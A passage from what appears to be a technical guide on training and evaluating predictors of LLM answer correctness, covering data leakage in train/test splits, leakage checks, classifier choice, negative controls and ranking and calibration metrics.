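Sharma and colleagues report that HARP's released code splits the data by answer. ACT-ViT's released code splits responses in a similar way, which does harm only if a question has more than one response. In *HARP*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) write that they trained on 75% of the questions that the model could answer and tested on "unseen data", which reads like a split by question. But when Sharma and colleagues ran HARP's released code once on their own Qwen answers, the four AUROC values were within 0.035 of the published ones and only 0.002 higher on average. When they split by question, the values were between 0.04 and 0.16 below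 the published ones.

This is good but indirect evidence that the published scores for Qwen come from an answer-level split. The evidence is weaker for Llama, because even the answer-level scores were 0.01 to 0.05 below the published ones, and Sharma and colleagues could not explain why. The best way to find out how a published predictor was tested is therefore to read the code that makes the split as well as the paper.

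### Questions the target model never gets right

Hu and colleagues also train only on "known" questions, meaning those for which at least one of the model's sampled answers is correct, and put all the answers to the other questions in the test data. Sharma and colleagues adopt this rule. On NQ-Open, Qwen gave at least one correct answer to only 360 of 3,610 questions. The test data therefore contain 32,500 wrong answers to the other 3,250 questions and about 900 answers to known questions.

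With an answer-level split, this creates another way to earn an undeserved score. Every correct test answer belongs to a known question, which almost certainly has other answers in training, while almost all the wrong test answers belong to questions that never occur there. Imagine a predictor that gives a score of 1 to any answer whose question occurs in training and 0 to all others. About 280 of the 900 answers to known questions are correct and 620 are wrong. The correct ones rank above the 32,500 wrong answers to unfamiliar questions and tie with the 620, so the AUROC is

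(32,500 + 620 / 2) / 33,120 ≈ 0.99

This predictor doesn't use any labels. For Qwen on the other three datasets, the number of known questions implies that its AUROC would be at least 0.74 on TruthfulQA, 0.82 on TyDiQA and 0.85 on TriviaQA. With a question-level split, no test question occurs in training, so every answer gets a score of 0 and the AUROC is 0.5.

The real predictors scored 0.81 to 0.91 on the leaky NQ-Open test with Qwen, so they got at most part of this credit. Since the training data contain only known questions, training cannot directly teach a predictor to give unfamiliar questions low scores. The predictor could still do so as a side effect, for example if it gives high scores only to answers that closely resemble correct answers in training. The comparison by Sharma and colleagues does not separate this effect from memorised success rates.

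With a question-level split, a predictor can no longer gain credit by recognising questions, but the training and test data still have very different proportions of correct answers. On NQ-Open with Qwen, about 31% of the test answers to known questions are correct, compared with less than 1% of all test answers. A predictor trained only on known questions will therefore give probabilities that are much too high for this test set, even if it ranks the answers well. Sorting questions into known and unknown also requires correctness labels, which an operator does not have for new questions. It seems better to split all the questions at random, including those the model never answers correctly.

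### People, passages and other shared material

Different questions can overlap so much that splitting by question still leaks information from the training set into the test set. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When the Wrong Key Wins* using ScientistQA, a dataset of questions about which of two scientists fits a description of awards, education and other attributes. Several questions can be about the same person, so the paper compares a random split with one that keeps all the questions about a person together.

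One of their predictors is a small neural network that reads the target model's hidden state. The other, their own, removes words from the question and measures how the target model's preference between the two people changes. These are the results on questions for which a separate check showed that the target model knew the relevant facts:

| Target model | Predictor | AUROC, grouped by person | AUROC, random split |
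|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hidden-state network | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Word removal | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Mistral 7B | Hidden-state network | 0.681 | 0.867 |
| Mistral 7B | Word removal | 0.824 | 0.846 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hidden-state network | 0.713 | 0.863 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Word removal | 0.861 | 0.887 |

The hidden-state network's score fell by between 0.14 and 0.19 when the people in the test data did not appear in the training data, while the word-removal predictor's score fell by at most 0.03. Under the random split, the network even scored higher than the word-removal predictor for Mistral.

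Tong and colleagues warn that the split was not the only difference. The grouped scores come from five-fold cross-validation, whereas the random-split scores are averages over separate test sets. Both methods tested on about a fifth of the questions at a time, so the amount of training data probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The paper is also inconsistent about its results. Its text gives the network's grouped score for Llama as 0.730 instead of 0.765, and says that the comparison was not completed for Mistral and Qwen, although the results table includes both. The Llama result is the most reliable, with a gap of 0.14 or 0.17 depending on which score is correct.

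It's less clear why word removal is so much less sensitive to the split. Its features mostly describe changes in preference rather than who the person is, but 80 of its 127 inputs also come from hidden states. The classifier may matter too. Word removal uses logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights, which makes it harder to memorise individual people.

Whether to group questions by subject, so that no person, place or product appears in both the training and test data, depends on what will be new when the predictor is in use. Suppose a company's assistant answers questions about the same 200 products every day. A test with new questions about those products matches this use well, and grouping by product would make the predictor look worse than it is. A general assistant will get questions about people and places that never occur in the training data, so its builder should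 group questions by person and place.

There are several other kinds of shared material:

- Passages. Reading-comprehension datasets such as SQuAD often have many questions about one passage, and a confusing passage can cause errors on all of them. Tong and colleagues keep all the questions about a passage together when they use DROP, a dataset of this kind.
- Paraphrases. "Who wrote Hamlet?" and "Who is the author of Hamlet?" are the same question for this purpose. TriviaQA contains duplicate questions, which Sharma and colleagues merged. If a builder rewords questions to measure the stability of answers, the answers to all the rewordings belong with the original question.
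- Several target models. Different models tend to find the same questions hard. If two models shared the easy and hard questions of the running example, a lookup table of one model's success rates would have an AUROC of 0.90 on the other model's answers. All models' answers to a question should therefore stay together. The same applies to tests on a new target model: when Sharma and colleagues trained a predictor on one model's answers and tested it on the other's, they trained it only on questions that were in the training data for both.

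### When leakage lowers the score

Leakage does not always make a predictor look better. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) trained a logistic regression on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect whether a passage contradicts what the model learned in training. The labels describe conflict rather than correctness, but the splitting problem is the same. The data came from NQ-Swap, which has two versions of each example, one with the original passage and one in which another name or date of the same type replaces the answer. The two versions are almost identical but have opposite labels.

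When Yen split the rows at random, many test rows had their counterparts in the training set. With hidden states from layer 8, the classifier's accuracy was 0.244, about half what guessing would achieve. Keeping each row and its counterpart on the same side of the split raised the accuracy to 0.56. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training row is wrong whenever that row is the counterpart. With 80% of the rows in training, it would be wrong on about 80% of the test rows for this reason alone.

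Something similar happens in the running example if every easy question has exactly nine correct answers and every hard question exactly one. When the only wrong answer to an easy question is in the test data, all the training answers are correct, so the lookup predictor gives the wrong answer a score of 1. Correct answers to easy questions usually score lower, because the wrong answer is usually in training and reduces the stored share. In pairs from two easy or two hard questions, the correct answer then scores lower three quarters of the time and ties otherwise, so these pairs average 0.125 instead of 0.5. The AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.125 ≈ 0.83.

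A mediocre score therefore does not prove that a split is clean. Leakage also makes the validation data useless for choosing between versions of a predictor. Yen's best layer reached an accuracy of about 0.88 with a correct split, and he warns against selecting a layer by its accuracy under the leaky split.

### A splitting procedure

The following procedure avoids all these forms of leakage, provided that the table records what the questions share:

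```
INPUT: one row per answer, with the question, passage, people named,
       pair number, target model, features and label

1. Clean and group
     keep one question from each set of near-duplicates
     link rows that share a question, rewording, passage, person or pair
     group = all rows connected by links, directly or through other rows

2. Split
     put a random 20% of the groups in the test set and lock it away
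     divide the other groups into 5 folds

3. Tune
     for each candidate setting (features, classifier, penalty):
         for each fold:
             fit the scaling on the other 4 folds
             select features on the other 4 folds
             fit the classifier on the other 4 folds
             score the answers in this fold
         record the average AUROC over the 5 folds

4. Refit
     take the setting with the best average
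     repeat scaling, selection and fitting on all 5 folds together

5. Test
     score the test set once and report the result
```

To find near-duplicates in step 1, a program can convert the questions to lowercase, remove punctuation and compare either their words or their embeddings. Someone should then read the pairs near the similarity threshold. It also helps to compare the reference answers, because questions such as "Who was the first president of France?" and "Who was the first president of Finland?" have almost the same wording but different answers. If a pair is doubtful, linking the two questions is safer than deleting one.

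Shared names can link questions in chains. If one question mentions Marie Curie and Pierre Curie and another mentions Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, all the questions about these three people belong in one group. Very common names, such as "United States", could connect most of the dataset, so the builder may need to link questions only by their main subjects. Large groups can also make the folds unequal. Tong and colleagues use a method that keeps each group whole while giving the folds similar shares of correct answers.

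Scaling puts features on a common scale, usually by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread. Sharma and colleagues compute these values from the training answers only, and Tong and colleagues do the same within each fold. Computing them from the full dataset often makes little difference because scaling doesn't use labels, but using only the training answers takes no extra work.

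Selecting features on the full dataset is much more serious. Suppose there are 200 questions with one answer each, half of the answers are correct, and all 10,000 features are random noise. The 20 features that correlate best with the labels will have correlations of about 0.24 in absolute value, purely by chance. If the builder selects these features before splitting the data, the chance correlations will also be present in the test data, and the predictor will have an AUROC of around 0.9. If the builder selects features using only the training data, the AUROC will be about 0.5. Splitting by question would not help, because no question appears in both the training and test data here.

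Choosing a setting by its test score has a similar but smaller effect. Sharma and colleagues used layers 15 to 23 for both models and all datasets. On TyDiQA with Llama, layers 7 to 15 would have given an AUROC of 0.856 instead of 0.825. Some of that difference may be real, but a researcher who tried many ranges of layers and reported the best one for each dataset could not tell how much of it was luck. Hu and colleagues compared versions of HARP with 32 to 1,024 features and settled on 256, but they describe no separate validation data for such choices. These settings, and any probability threshold, should be chosen in the tuning loop in step 3.

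In a small dataset, a single test set may contain too few questions for a reliable score. TyDiQA has only 440 questions, so a 20% test set would have 88. Nested cross-validation tests on every question by repeating steps 2 to 5 five times, with a different fifth of the groups as the test set each time, and averaging the five test scores. The tuning loop runs again in each repetition and may pick different settings, so the average describes the whole building procedure rather than any one predictor. The builder therefore must not use the five test scores to change the procedure and then run it again.

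### Checking a split

The number of rows reveals almost nothing about a split. Sharma and colleagues found that the two splits gave training and test sets of nearly identical size, and the same is true of the running example with 75% of the data in training:

| | Answer-level split | Question-level split |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in training | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Answers in the test data | 2,500 | 2,500 |
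| Share of correct test answers | about 50% | about 50% |
| Questions in training | 1,000 | 750 |
| Questions in the test data | about 944 | 250 |
| Questions in both | about 944 | 0 |

Only the last three rows differ. Readers can see the problem if a paper reports the number of questions in each part as well as the number of answers. Here the parts contain 1,000 and 944 questions, but there are only 1,000 questions in total, so some questions must be in both.

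The basic check in the code is to list the questions in each part and stop the program if any question appears in both. If the groups are also meant to keep people, passages or pairs from appearing in both parts, the check should cover those too. It should compare the text of the questions as well as their identification numbers, because some datasets give each row its own number, even when two rows contain the same question. Checking only for identical rows would miss a question that appears in both parts with different answers.

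Paraphrases can pass this check. To find them, a program can pair each test question with the most similar training question, and someone can then read the fifty most similar pairs. If several of those pairs are the same question in different words, the threshold for near-duplicates was too strict.

A builder can also use the lookup predictor to check whether any questions appear in both the training and test data. The builder stores the share of correct training answers for each question, gives every unfamiliar question the same default score, and computes the AUROC on the test data. If the split is correct, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 because all the scores are equal. Any other value means that some questions overlap. The same test works with people or passages in place of questions. Shuffling the labels, which the next section covers, cannot replace this test because it destroys the per-question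 success rates that the leak depends on.

These checks would all miss features selected on the full dataset. To catch that, the builder can delete the test rows from the data file and run the training code again with the same random seed and folds. The scaling values, selected features and fitted weights should not change. If any of them do, the test data influenced the training. This check also catches scaling on the full dataset, and it does not require reading the code line by line.

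Finally, a builder can deliberately run the predictor with an answer-level split, as Sharma and colleagues did. A large gain shows that the predictor can exploit familiar questions, so even a few missed duplicates could matter. A small gain suggests that duplicates are not a major problem, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts such as topic and task type, which work on new questions too.

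## Fitting the classifier and showing that it adds something

Once the data are split, regularised logistic regression is a good first classifier to try because it takes seconds to fit, works with a few hundred labels and has only one important setting. A more complex classifier is worth using only if it beats logistic regression on validation data, and neither is worth using unless it beats the best single feature.

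### Regularised logistic regression

Ordinary logistic regression finds the weights that make the training labels most probable. If there are few labels or many features, these weights partly fit accidents of the training data. Regularisation discourages this with a penalty on large weights, so that fitting minimises

−(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

where n is the number of training answers, yᵢ is the label of answer i and pᵢ = σ(w·xᵢ + b) is its predicted probability of being correct. The first part is the log loss. The second part, the L2 penalty, shrinks the weights towards zero, and a larger λ shrinks them more. The L1 penalty from the phrase regressions uses |wⱼ| instead of wⱼ² and sets many weights to exactly zero. The builder tries several values of λ and keeps the one with the best average score on the validation folds, each of which should contain whole questions.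 Some programs ask for C instead, which is inversely proportional to λ.

Putting the features on a common scale before fitting is important because the penalty otherwise depends on their units. Suppose the standard deviation is 50 words for answer length and 0.2 for the agreement share. For both to change w·x by 0.5 per standard deviation, length needs a weight of 0.01 and agreement a weight of 2.5. The squares of these weights are 0.0001 and 6.25, so the penalty would suppress agreement and leave length almost untouched.

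Some answers will lack a value for some feature, for example because the target model did not state its confidence as a number. The operator still needs a score for these answers, so they can't be dropped. A simple remedy is to replace the missing value with the training median and add a feature that is 1 if the value was missing and 0 otherwise. The choice of replacement can matter. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* uses the average similarity between consecutive reasoning steps, which does not exist for a trace with one step. Its code gives such traces the maximum value of 1, as if their reasoning were perfectly smooth. This affected 0.07% of the traces from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite but 16.5% of those from MiniCPM-o 4.5.

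Correlated features do little harm to the predictions but make the weights hard to interpret. If two features are identical, only the sum of their weights matters, so the pairs (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) all give the same predictions. Of these, (0.5, 0.5) has the smallest L2 penalty because its sum of squares is smallest. The L1 penalty is the same for (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). When two features are nearly identical, the L1 penalty often gives one of them a weight of zero, and which one can depend on chance variation in the training data.

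### Ten features and 1,000 labels

Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, tested logistic regression on features that need only the text of a model's answers. They collected five answers to the original prompt and five to each of four altered versions. The alterations were paraphrasing the text by translating it into French and back, moving sentences around, repeating a sentence containing a name, and deleting common words such as "the". For each set of five answers, they counted the different meanings and computed the average word overlap between pairs, which gave ten features in total. An eleventh feature, for longer responses, measured whether one part of a response contradicted another.

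They trained on 1,000 questions per dataset, tested on the rest and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives the AUROC, with that of the best of seven label-free scores in brackets:

| Dataset | Llama-2 13B | Flan-UL2 | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.88 (0.79) | 0.95 (0.87) | 0.81 (0.76) | 0.96 (0.94) |
| SQuAD | 0.83 (0.74) | 0.80 (0.70) | 0.84 (0.70) | 0.91 (0.86) |
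| CoQA | 0.92 (0.78) | 0.87 (0.79) | 0.81 (0.79) | 0.95 (0.91) |
| Natural Questions | 0.85 (0.75) | 0.93 (0.86) | 0.83 (0.78) | 0.93 (0.90) |

The regression was better in all 16 cases, by 0.02 to 0.14. Giving the label-free methods the same number of answers changed their scores by at most 0.01, so the extra answers do not explain the regression's advantage. The gains were smallest on average for GPT-4, the strongest model. On news summaries by BART, an older model, plain word overlap among repeated outputs beat the regression on both datasets.

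With 250 labeled training questions instead of 1,000, the AUROC was 0.03 lower on average but still above the best label-free score in 13 of the 16 cases. Adding the words of the prompt as up to 256 extra features barely helped and sometimes lowered the score, probably through overfitting.

The paper does not mention keeping questions about the same passage in the same data split, which matters for SQuAD and CoQA. The effect is probably small, since a classifier with ten weights can't memorise many passages. A bigger limitation is that nearly all the features describe the set of answers to a question rather than any one answer, so the predictor can't help choose between those answers.

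### Random forests and boosted trees

Logistic regression assumes that each feature pushes the score in one direction by an amount that doesn't depend on the other features. This is often wrong. For example, a very low token probability is a warning sign in a two-word answer but almost inevitable in a long one. Decision trees can learn such combinations, and they can also learn that accuracy rises and then falls as traces get longer. A random forest averages many independently grown trees, while boosting adds small trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it.

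Trees usually need more labels, because each branch estimates the share of correct answers from only part of the data. A few thousand questions seems a sensible starting point. Kamath and colleagues trained their seven-feature forest on 3,200. The number of questions matters here, not the number of answers, because 2,000 answers to 200 questions provide only 200 different values of semantic entropy. Even with enough labels, the extra flexibility of trees may not help. In the comparison on 30 uncertainty features per reasoning trace, logistic regression beat boosting in nine of ten cases.

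Liu and colleagues used random forests on answers from Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. For free-form answers, the smaller feature set has 20 numbers, such as the average, maximum and standard deviation of token entropy. Half of the 20 are computed from the question and half from the answer. The larger set adds 300 hidden-state values, selected from thousands by three measures of how well each value predicts the label. The tasks were TriviaQA, CoQA, MMLU and French-to-English translation, giving twelve combinations of model and task.

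With the smaller set, the forest beat the best untrained score in ten of the twelve, tied in one and lost in one, with a median gain of 0.012 AUROC. This slightly understates the benefit, because the best untrained score was picked using the test data. Adding hidden states improved the forest in all twelve, by a further 0.029 at the median. The largest improvement was for LLaMA2-7B on CoQA, from 0.603 for the best untrained score to 0.667 with the smaller set and 0.807 with hidden states. Some of this may be an artefact of the labels, which came from word overlap, because a hidden state can easily reveal that an answer is long or badly formatted.

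For the question-answering tasks, the first 2,000 question-answer pairs were the test data and the rest were the training data. The paper doesn't mention passages, but if the pairs were in their original order, at most one CoQA passage would have pairs in both sets. The paper also doesn't say whether the test answers were excluded when selecting hidden-state values. Including them could raise the score noticeably, because there were thousands of candidate values.

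The classifier can use hidden states from a different model than the one that wrote the answer. On TriviaQA, when Gemma-7B processed LLaMA2-7B's answers, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.925 using Gemma-7B's hidden states, compared with 0.897 using LLaMA2-7B's own. The method therefore works for a target model available only through an interface.

### Fine-tuning a language model

A language model can also serve as the classifier, reading the question and answer directly. Kapoor and colleagues compared three ways of doing this with LLaMA-2 and Mistral models. The simplest trained a probe, here a small neural network, on the final hidden state and left the language model unchanged. The other two fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. One of these kept the small network, and the other asked the model in words whether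 the answer was correct.

They trained on about 20,000 questions from 16 other datasets and tested mainly on MMLU, with one answer per question. On multiple-choice questions, the probe alone beat the untrained methods. On open-ended questions, only the versions that changed the model did well, and the one that asked the model in words whether its answer was correct did best. Adding a penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions reduced the average calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised the AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%.

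They varied the number of labels from 200 to 20,000. About 1,000 labels worked almost as well as 20,000, and adding more helped less after about 5,000. So fine-tuning needs no more labels than a forest, perhaps because the model already encodes a lot of knowledge about the subject matter. Its drawback is the computation it needs, about one to three days of GPU time in total for each training run, spread over four GPUs. Fine-tuning makes most sense when errors can only be recognised by understanding the answer, and when the builder can run a language model alongside the target model.

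The fine-tuned model doesn't have to be the target model, since Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at predicting whether LLaMA-2 7B's answers were correct. General-purpose sentence embeddings, which contain nothing about the target model's internal activity, did about as well as the probe. A good score from a probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has special access to its own knowledge.

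### What has followed since 2024

More recent studies support some of these results. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) used a simpler combination, a weighted average of confidence scores, and tuned the weights on graded answers. The average generally did better than the individual scores. In the 2026 comparison by Sharma and colleagues, the random forest on Qwen's hidden states clearly beat the best untrained score on new NQ-Open questions, so hidden states seem to add something even with a clean split. The case for combining small sets of hand-designed features is weaker.

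### Comparisons that show a gain

A high AUROC doesn't show that the classifier was worth fitting. The report should also include the scores of simpler predictors on the same test questions, as in this invented example:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Answer length alone | 0.58 |
| Answer probability alone | 0.70 |
| Agreement share alone (best single feature on validation data) | 0.76 |
| All features | 0.78 |
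| All except agreement features | 0.72 |
| All except token-probability features | 0.77 |
| All except wording and length | 0.78 |

The fitted combination scores 0.02 higher than agreement alone, which needs no fitting. Whether that gain justifies collecting the labels depends on the use and on whether the gain could be due to chance. The builder can leave out wording and length without lowering the score.

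*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* compares its classifier with the best single feature as part of the method. The target models answered each question about audio, images or video six times. The features measure how coherent the reasoning steps are and how closely they match the recording or picture. For each of four question types, the method uses 20% of the questions to fit an L1 logistic regression to five features and to choose between that regression and the best single feature. The remaining questions are test data.

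In six of the eight combinations of model and question type, the final predictor had the same test AUROC as the single feature that did best on the fitting data. In the other two, it was ahead by just 0.0014 and 0.0001. (The text reports a gain of 0.0194 in one case, but the results table shows none there.) The evidence that the regression added little is stronger than it looks, because the regression had an advantage. Its weights were fitted to the same answers used to choose which predictor to keep.

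The features were too similar for a combination to help. Among eight features of this kind, the average rank correlation was 0.91 for Gemini and 0.94 for MiniCPM. Their correlation with the spread of the six answers was much lower, at 0.41 and 0.23. A builder who wants a better predictor should therefore try a different kind of feature before a different classifier. Choosing among a few features needs very few labels. In seven of the eight combinations, 25 labelled questions gave about the same AUROC as the full fitting set.

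High correlations between features also affect the results of removing them. For Gemini, the average AUROC was 0.612 with all five features, 0.610 with only the coherence features and 0.603 with only the match to the recording or picture. Removing either group lowered the AUROC only slightly because the other group could almost replace it. A small loss therefore means that a group adds little to the others, though it may still be informative on its own. The loss is the right number for deciding which features to compute in a product, while testing a feature alone shows whether it contains any information.

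The best single feature must be chosen using the validation data. Choosing the best of the eight signals for each question type by its test score would have raised the average AUROC from 0.608 to 0.624 for Gemini and from 0.662 to 0.674 for MiniCPM. These increases, of 0.016 and 0.012, are larger than the fitted predictor's real advantage over plain agreement, which was 0.012 for Gemini and 0.004 for MiniCPM.

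Another useful comparison holds the strongest untrained score, agreement, constant. The researchers compared questions only when their majority answers had the same share of the six votes, so agreement alone had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On Gemini's visual questions, the AUROC of the feature that measures the match to the picture then fell from 0.73 to 0.58. Most of the feature's apparent success came from agreement, which is part of how the paper computes each confidence score, but the feature also added some new information.

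### Are label-free scores a fair comparison?

A trained predictor is fitted to labels from the dataset on which it is tested, while a label-free score is not. Comparing the two is therefore an unfair test of which signal contains more information, but it is an appropriate way to decide what an operator with 1,000 labels should use, provided that the label-free score can use those labels too.

When a single score is used for ranking, labels can only help choose the score and show whether high values go with correct answers or errors. The direction can be unexpected. On Gemini's audio questions, agreement among answers had an AUROC of 0.45, so more agreement went with slightly more errors. A small labelled sample can reveal such a reversal, though an AUROC this close to 0.5 takes many questions to distinguish from 0.5.

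Fitting confidence scores to labels can greatly reduce their calibration error. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each score separately, and calibration errors were 0.05 to 0.63 before fitting and 0.007 to 0.07 after. One score's error fell from 0.63 to 0.01, although its ranking of the answers did not change. Pedapati and colleagues report calibration errors of 0.01 to 0.06 for question answering, lower than those of all the label-free scores. They do not describe fitting those scores to the labels in the same way, so much of the advantage may come from the labels rather than the features.

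Unlike label-free scores, the trained predictor can also learn the labeller's mistakes. Pedapati and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both labelled answers by word overlap with a threshold of 0.3, and neither reports answer length as a baseline. Pedapati and colleagues asked for answers of fewer than five words, so length probably had less influence on their results. A fair test uses labels checked by people and compares at least three methods: the untrained score as it is, the best single score after using the labels to choose and calibrate it, and the full predictor.

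### Negative controls

A negative control is a test that the predictor should fail. If it passes anyway, some of its normal score probably comes from something other than the intended signal.

The simplest control is to randomly shuffle the labels among the answers and repeat the whole procedure, including the split, the feature selection and the tuning. The features then have no real connection to the labels, so the average AUROC over many shuffles should be 0.5. Shuffling has to come first, because if the builder mistakenly selects features on the full dataset before shuffling, the control can miss that mistake.

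Shuffling the labels row by row doesn't detect an answer-level split. In the running example, the lookup predictor scores 0.90 by memorising each question's success rate. After a row-by-row shuffle, every question has a success rate near 50%, so memorising the rates no longer helps and the control gives 0.5, which makes the split look clean.

To keep the success rates, the builder can move labels in blocks, giving each question all ten labels of another question. An easy question may then have one "correct" answer and a hard one nine. The rates no longer depend on the content of the questions, but a predictor can still memorise them if the same questions appear in training and test data. The expected average AUROCs are:

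| Procedure | True labels | Shuffled by row | Shuffled by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup predictor, answer-level split | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Lookup predictor, question-level split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Easy-or-hard predictor, question-level split | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Noise features selected on the full dataset | about 0.9 | about 0.9 | about 0.9 |

The last row is the earlier example with 200 questions and 10,000 random features. If the data contain groups such as passages or people, the blocks should be whole groups.

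The third row shows another limit of this control. The easy-or-hard predictor passes both shuffles, although it uses no information about individual answers. Shuffling can reveal that a procedure produces a good score when there is no real signal, but it can't reveal shortcuts or a labeller's bias towards short answers, because it removes their effects along with the real signal.

A similar control replaces the real features with the same number of random ones and keeps the true labels. With 4,096 random features and 1,000 training answers, a logistic regression without a penalty can fit the training labels perfectly, but its test AUROC should be about 0.5. Random numbers drawn separately for each answer will again fail to reveal an answer-level split. Giving all ten answers to a question the same random number does reveal it, because a random forest can use that number to identify the question.

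It can be more informative to corrupt just one part of the data. Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in their training data with incorrect ones but kept the original labels. The only remaining connection was between the labels and the questions. The fine-tuned model still did about as well as a probe trained on the real answers, but much worse than a model fine-tuned on them. So the fine-tuned predictor learned a good deal about which questions lead to errors, and also something about the answers themselves. (Question-only baselines test this more directly.)

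The omnimodal study gave each question the recordings and pictures of another question of the same type and recomputed how well the answers matched them, repeating this 200 times. The match predicted correctness better with the true media in all eight combinations of model and question type, by an average of 0.027 AUROC. But in the final confidence score, the advantage shrank to between 0.003 and 0.007, which could be chance. That score divides each answer's value by the total for the question, so anything that all the answers share cancels out. Because a feature can pass a control while the finished predictor hardly uses what it measures, it is best to run the control on both the feature and the predictor.

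To test the labeller, the builder replaces each question's reference answer with one from another question that asks for the same kind of thing, such as a date, and relabels the model's answers. Nearly all of them should now be labelled incorrect, and most of the remaining "correct" labels are mistakes. For example, with word-overlap F1 and a threshold of 0.3, "9 November 1989" would be labelled correct against the reference "3 November 1992", because one shared word out of three gives a score of 0.33. If a predictor trained on the real labels also predicts these false ones, it has probably learned what kind of answer the labeller tends to mark correct. This control needs a large sample because few answers will be labelled correct.

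### What the weights mean

It is tempting to read the weights of a logistic regression as a list of reasons why answers are right or wrong. Correlated features make this unsafe. Suppose agreement among repeated answers has a correlation of 0.5 with correctness, agreement across reworded prompts has one of 0.4, and the two have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. In a linear regression on standardised features, where the weights have a simple formula, they are

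w₁ = (0.5 − 0.9 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.74

w₂ = (0.4 − 0.9 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ −0.26

The second weight, on agreement across rewordings, is negative, even though answers with more agreement are more often correct. If agreement's correlation with correctness were 0.47 instead of 0.40, the weight would be positive. A difference of that size can easily arise by chance in a few hundred answers.

Pedapati and colleagues ranked their features by weight. For SQuAD, the top feature for all four models was the similarity of answers after reordering sentences, and for Flan-UL2 it was the only feature with a weight above 0.0001. They conclude that sensitivity to sentence order is a strong sign of error. That may be true, but their other features also measure how much the answers vary, so several may contain nearly the same information. One could test this by removing the top feature, fitting the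 regression again and seeing whether another feature takes its place with little loss of performance. Fitting on many random samples of the training questions would also show how stable the ranking is.

Even if a feature's weight is stable, changing the feature may not change correctness. If an operator sets the temperature to zero, the target model will give nearly the same answer every time. The agreement share will rise to about 1 for every question, and a predictor that relies on it will give all the answers high scores, even though the model itself has not changed.

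## Measuring ranking, probabilities and practical value

A predictor can rank answers well but give misleading probabilities, and even one that ranks well and gives accurate probabilities may not improve any decision. The measure to report therefore depends on how the predictor will be used. For choosing between answers to the same question, it should be within-question AUROC rather than pooled AUROC.

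### Ranking when errors are rare

AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so it can conceal how much work a predictor creates. Suppose an operator flags low-scoring answers for a person to check, and the threshold catches 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 answers:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are wrong |
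|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,400 | 350 | 87% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |

The AUROC can be the same in both rows, but in the second row about six of every seven flagged answers are correct.

The last column is the precision of the flags. Their recall is the share of wrong answers they catch, here 80% in both rows. (The section on labels used both terms for word overlap.) A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Average precision, often called AUPRC, summarizes the curve in one number. To compute it, raise the threshold until it just flags each wrong answer in turn, record the precision each time, and average the results. If ten answers are sorted from lowest score to highest and the wrong ones are first, third and tenth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/10) / 3 ≈ 0.66.

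Random scores have an average precision about equal to the share of wrong answers. A value of 0.30 is therefore no better than chance in the first row of the table and excellent in the second. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026), a study on detecting lung disease from voice recordings, reports this chance level beside every average precision, which is good practice. Average precision also depends on which class the predictor is meant to find. If 99% of answers are correct and the target class is correct answers, random scores have an average precision of about 0.99. Swapping the classes and reversing the scores does not change AUROC, however.

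It seems best to report both average precision and AUROC, even when one class is rare. Many researchers recommend average precision in that case, but the argument for it is weaker than it sounds. If one predictor's curve is better everywhere, it scores higher on both measures. If the curves cross, according to *Resolving power* (2023), average precision favours the predictor that does better when there are few false alarms, but it is also an imprecise estimate in small, unbalanced samples. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that average precision is not generally superior, and warn that it can favour improvements in groups where the rare class is more common. For example, better ranking on medical questions could raise an error predictor's average precision more than better ranking on history questions, just because the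 target model makes more medical errors.

Chen and colleagues object to all such averages because easy cases dominate them. A method can have an AUROC of 0.80 and still assign high confidence to a dangerous error. They propose setting the threshold so that only a very small, fixed share of correct answers, such as 0.1%, triggers a false alarm, and then reporting the share of errors caught. This measure is directly relevant to practice, but it needs a lot of data. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the threshold depends on only the ten lowest-scoring of 10,000 correct test answers.

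### Checking the probabilities

Suppose a predictor has scored 1,000 test answers, 700 of them correct. To keep the arithmetic short, it gives only four different scores:

| Score | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 400 | 372 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 258 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 56 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 14 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

As a formula, the expected calibration error is

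ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share correct − average score|

This gives 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.082. Most of this total comes from the third group, whose answers are right much less often than their score of 0.50 implies.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

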